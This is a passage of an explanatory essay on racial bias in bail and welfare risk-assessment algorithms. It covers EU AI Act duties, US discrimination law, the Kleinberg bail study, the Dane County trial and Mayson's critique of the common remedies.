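The EU AI Act's *Article 10* sets out such duties in detail for "high-risk" systems, which include many tools for policing, courts and public benefits. Training data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. They must also suit the place and setting where people will use the system. Developers must state their assumptions about what the data measure, so they should have to disclose when they use arrests as a proxy label. They must look for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination, particularly in feedback loops, where a system's outputs affect its future inputs. They must then take steps to prevent or reduce those biases, and they must identify any gaps in the data.

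The rules for these systems do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published that July, postponed them. The new date is 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late. Only one, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated that month. The Act's ban on predicting crime solely from profiling or personality traits, however, has applied since February 2025.

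The amendment also added the EU AI Act's *Article 4a*, which allows developers to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias in a high-risk system. Developers need this data to compare error rates between ethnic groups. It is less clear whether the article would allow a tool to use each defendant's ethnicity every time it calculates a score, as some corrections require.

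The effect of these duties will depend largely on how regulators interpret them, because a sample can be perfectly representative of arrest records and still have a badly biased label. It is also unclear whether a simple points checklist like the PSA would count as an AI system.

### The American conflict over using race

American discrimination law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of race or another protected characteristic. Disparate impact means applying a neutral rule that harms one group more than another without a good enough reason. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), for example, the US Supreme Court ruled against an employer, regardless of its intentions, because its diploma and test requirements excluded many Black workers and had no proven connection with the job.

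That ruling applied an employment statute. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the Supreme Court held that an unequal effect does not by itself violate the Constitution's equal protection guarantee. The challenger must show that the government intended to discriminate. A defendant who proves only that a bail tool flags more Black people will therefore usually lose a constitutional claim. But if the government openly uses race in deciding how to treat people, it must show that doing so is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, which is a very demanding test.

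The law can therefore make it riskier to correct a biased tool than to leave it alone. Suppose the invented county's two groups are racial groups. Because police record a larger share of reoffenders in A than in B, the accurate correction uses a threshold of 15% for A and 10% for B. If one person from each group scores 12%, the true risk is 20% for the person from A and 30% for the one from B, so the corrected tool flags only the person from B. That person can correctly complain that someone of another race with the same score went free.

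The two theories can conflict, as they did in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done much better than Black candidates and the city feared a disparate-impact lawsuit. The Supreme Court held that discarding the results was itself disparate treatment, because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost such a lawsuit.

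Developers are probably safest making corrections before they score anyone and applying the same formula to everybody, for example by replacing arrests for any offence with a more reliable label. Developers can still use race to test the result. Federal pressure to look for disparate impact has weakened because a presidential order of April 2025 told agencies to give such cases low priority. Mayson finds no useful guidance in the law on how to choose between fairness measures.

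### How algorithms compare with judges

If a court rejects a tool, a judge still has to decide whom to release, so the court should compare the tool with how judges decide without it.

The best-known attempt is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), a study of bail in New York City by Jon Kleinberg and four colleagues. Like Arnold and colleagues' audit, it relied on lenient and strict judges who receive comparable cases, but it used them differently. The method works like this, with invented numbers:

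1. A lenient judge and a strict judge each receive 1,000 comparable defendants. The lenient judge releases 900 and the strict judge releases 700.
2. The algorithm ranks the 900 people whom the lenient judge released, and the researchers pretend to detain the 200 with the highest scores.
3. That leaves 700 people, the same number as the strict judge released. All of their outcomes are known, because the lenient judge really did release them.

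| | Released | Missed hearings |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 900 | 180 |
| Strict judge | 700 | 126 |
| Lenient judge, then the algorithm | 700 | 100 |

Here the algorithm does better than the strict judge, with 26 fewer missed hearings for the same number of people in jail. But this method can only test an algorithm that detains more people than the lenient judge, because it provides no outcomes for people whom even lenient judges detain. To estimate the effect of replacing judges' decisions entirely, the researchers had to make assumptions about those people, and they tried several.

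According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, simulations showed that the algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without increasing the jail population, or reduce the number of people in jail by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. "Crime" here mainly means missed court dates, so the first figure does not mean that violence would fall by a quarter.

The study also found that the algorithm could achieve these gains while reducing racial disparities in who went to jail. When the algorithm selected people by risk alone, the racial mix in jail stayed about the same. Disparities fell when the researchers put limits on that mix, with little effect on crime. This result fits less easily with Arnold and colleagues' estimate that an algorithm trained on New York data had a larger racial gap than the judges, but the two studies used different measures. Arnold's team compared Black and white defendants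 with equal misconduct potential, whereas Kleinberg's team looked at the share of jailed people who were Black or Hispanic.

Even when people agree on a measure, a tool can reduce the jail population while widening the gap between groups. Suppose judges in the invented county detain 250 of 1,000 people in group A and 300 of 1,000 in group B. With a tool, the county could detain 120 people from A and 180 from B without any increase in crime. The gap in detention rates would grow from 5 percentage points to 6, but 120 fewer people from B would be in jail. Someone who cares only about the gap would reject the tool, and many members of B would reasonably disagree.

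Part of the algorithm's advantage came from judges' inconsistency. Strict judges detained extra people from across the whole range of predicted risk, not just the riskiest defendants. Judges also seemed to give too much weight to the current charge, and were most likely to release high-risk people when that charge was minor. Even a model trained to imitate the judges' decisions did better than the judges, probably because it applied their usual reasoning more consistently. That model would still reproduce any prejudice the judges shared.

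Ashesh Rambachan (2024) used the same data with weaker assumptions about what judges were trying to achieve. He estimated that at least 20% of judges made systematic mistakes about risk. Using an algorithm only where those mistakes occurred was better than leaving every decision to judges. Whether it was better to have the algorithm make every decision depended on how much weight someone gave to avoiding misconduct relative to avoiding detention.

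The New York algorithm was also more sophisticated than the checklists courts use. Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) compared the recommendations of one such checklist, the PSA, with judges' own decisions. They found that the PSA produced more false positives than the judges did and recommended cash bail unnecessarily often. Evidence that a good algorithm could beat judges is therefore a poor reason to adopt the PSA.

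### What happens when judges see the scores

A tool can also predict well but change very little, because judges can ignore it. The strongest evidence comes from the first randomised field trial of a risk assessment tool in court, in Dane County, Wisconsin. The judge saw the PSA's scores and recommendation in some cases but not in others. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report no significant difference in how often the judge's decisions with and without the PSA were wrong about who would reoffend. The result was the same for men and women and across racial groups.

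The trial covered 1,891 cases, and the main outcomes occurred in close to 30% of them. If about half the cases included scores, chance alone could produce a difference of roughly

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.3 \times 0.7}{945}} \approx 0.04$$

or 4 percentage points in either direction. The trial is good evidence against a large effect, but it could easily have missed one of 2 points, and the results for individual racial groups are less precise. It was also a test of one tool in one county.

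Judges followed most of the recommendations they saw, but this does not show that the recommendations influenced them. A judge who ignored the tool could still make the decision it recommended in, say, 70% of cases.

A review of 22 studies without random assignment found bigger effects. The odds ratio for incarceration with a tool, compared to without one, was 0.63, which would lower a rate of 50% to about 39%. The odds ratio for reoffending was 0.85, which would lower a rate of 30% to about 27%. But more than half the studies had a serious risk of bias. For instance, a court that introduces a tool as part of a wider reform may jail fewer people because of the rest of the reform.

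Discrimination can enter after a tool has produced its score. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac (2024) studied judges in Virginia who received recommendations to divert some offenders from prison. The judges often departed from the recommendations, and when they did, Black offenders tended to receive longer sentences, while young, married or employed people tended to receive shorter ones. Removing every racial gap from such a tool's recommendations could therefore still leave a gap in the sentences. The recommendations also influenced judges less over time, which does not suggest that judges were becoming dependent on them.

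Discouraging all departures from a tool's advice would be a mistake. Victoria Angelova and colleagues (2025) studied 62 judges and found that some made better decisions than the algorithm when they overruled it. These judges were less likely to release people with aggravating circumstances or violent charges involving an adult. Judges who did worse than the algorithm were more likely to detain people with an out-of-state address, which was not a particularly good predictor of misconduct. A court could record overrides and show judges how theirs turned out, though it will not learn whether the people they detained would have committed misconduct if released.

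### Mayson's argument

Mayson argues that most proposals for fixing biased tools miss the main problem. All prediction relies on the future resembling the past unless someone intervenes. If Black people were arrested more often in the past, an accurate tool will predict a higher risk of arrest for them. She compares prediction to a mirror. An algorithm reflects the records clearly, while a judge's intuition reflects the judge's experience less clearly. She therefore rejects three popular remedies.

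The towns of Ashby and Colby illustrate her argument. Each has 1,000 people. In Ashby, 500 people have a 60% risk of reoffending, compared with 200 in Colby, and everyone else in both towns has a 20% risk. Suppose the difference between the towns comes from a long history of unequal opportunities.

Dropping inputs that correlate with race, or in this case with town, is one remedy, but the tool will keep giving Ashby higher scores until the developer also drops the facts that identify high-risk people, because those facts are more common in Ashby. Everyone will then score 34%, the average for both towns, and the scores will no longer distinguish high-risk people from low-risk people.

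Another remedy is to equalise the results. If the court flags the 350 highest-risk people in each town, it will flag all 200 high-risk people in Colby plus 150 others whose risk is only 20%. In Ashby it will leave 150 people with a 60% risk unflagged. Mayson objects that such a tool ranks people within their own group instead of assessing them as individuals. She accepts that unequal policing may have distorted arrest records. But she argues that a developer who equalises the scores without knowing how much crime each group actually commits is replacing one unverified estimate with another.

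The last remedy is to stop using algorithms. Mayson objects that judges would still predict who is dangerous from the same unequal past, and that nobody could see how they did it.

She would instead change what officials predict and how they respond. Legislators and courts should specify which risks matter, such as serious violence. If nobody can measure one of those risks without racial distortion, officials should not use it to justify detention or other coercion. If they can measure it fairly, they should try support before restraint.

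Changing the response to a high score would also change which errors matter. If a high COMPAS score led only to an offer of job training, false positives would do little harm. The serious error would be missing people who could have used the help. COMPAS made that error more often with white defendants, so they would have more reason to complain.

This is closer to what COMPAS was for. The report in Loomis's case stated that COMPAS scores should help officials find people who would benefit from a programme and choose what to work on during supervision.

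Support still requires separate evidence of who benefits, because the people at highest risk are not always those whom a programme helps most. Suppose a text reminder lowers the chance of a missed hearing from 60% to 55% for one type of defendant and from 30% to 15% for another. Sending 100 reminders to the first type prevents 5 missed hearings, while sending 100 to the second prevents 15. A court with a limited budget should therefore predict how much a reminder will help each defendant rather than how likely each is to miss a hearing. Support is less harmful than restraint only if people can refuse it, because a compulsory programme that sends people to jail for missing appointments is also coercive.

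### How far the argument holds

Mayson is right that a perfect prediction from an unequal world will be unequal. But the records are often inaccurate, and some distortions can be corrected without knowing the true crime rate. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull's correction of New York bail scores removed the racial gap among defendants with equal misconduct potential, with almost no loss of accuracy. It adjusted the inputs, which Mayson's argument suggests would be futile or harmful. However, the correction treated recorded arrests as accurate, so it did not address the distortion that worries Mayson most.

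Her claim that judges' predictions are probably just as unequal as an algorithm's is empirical, and the results of the New York studies conflict. The answer probably depends on the tool, the judges and the measure of inequality.

Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein argue in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018) that algorithms can make discrimination easier to detect. A judge may not know, or may not admit, why he detained someone. With an algorithm, an investigator can examine the choice of label, the inputs and the training data, and can rerun the model with any of them changed to separate the part of a racial gap that comes from the developer's choices from the part that reflects existing inequality.

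Lighthouse Reports tested Rotterdam's welfare algorithm by changing one characteristic at a time and measuring how the scores changed. Nobody can have a caseworker judge the same claim thousands of times with only the claimant's language changed. But the journalists needed nearly two years of requests and an accidental data leak to run their test. Loomis never learned how COMPAS weighed his answers, and South Wales Police could not find out what was in the facial recognition company's training data.

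Katyal's *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a law review article written around 2019, identifies this secrecy as a central obstacle to enforcing civil rights. Katyal doubted that American legislators would act soon, so she proposed codes of conduct, impact statements and protection for employees who reveal problems. More simply, a public body buying a tool can refuse to sign the contract unless it and independent auditors get access to the training data and the model.

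An investigator with access to every file could establish that a developer had used arrests as the label, but could not tell from those files how many offences the police had missed. The optimistic argument is therefore stronger for biases that developers introduce than for biases in what officials recorded.

### The case for abolition

Some critics want courts to stop using risk assessment tools. The Pretrial Justice Institute, an American group that had promoted them for years, withdrew its support in 2020 and concluded that they had no place in an equitable pretrial system. Critics argue that a numerical score makes old racial inequalities look like scientific facts about individuals. The legal scholar Bernard Harcourt calls risk a proxy for race, because the tools rely heavily on criminal history, which reflects past policing and punishment that fell disproportionately on Black people.

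Mayson replies that without the tools, judges would go on making the same predictions less openly. That is an objection to abolishing the tools and changing nothing else, but not to a proposal that would also stop the state from jailing anyone on the basis of a prediction. If courts could detain a defendant only for something he had already done, such as deliberately fleeing an earlier trial, they would have much less need for a formula or a judge's guess. The main disagreement is then about public safety and whether preventive detention is ever just, which better training data cannot settle.

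The Dane County trial can support either keeping the scores or dropping them. If scores hardly change judges' decisions, a court loses little by dropping the scores, but it also has little reason to expect fairer decisions afterwards. An unsure court could run its own trial, showing judges the scores in some randomly chosen cases and comparing those cases with the rest on who goes to jail, who misses court and how both differ by race.

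Benefit agencies, unlike bail courts, can choose at random whom to check. Random selection requires no prediction and cannot repeat past suspicions about particular groups, but it finds fewer violations. If Rotterdam's model was as good as the city claimed, random selection would have found about 11 fewer violations per 100 checks. The city would have had to weigh those 11 cases against the risk of repeatedly investigating the same kinds of people because of a model it could not show to be fair.
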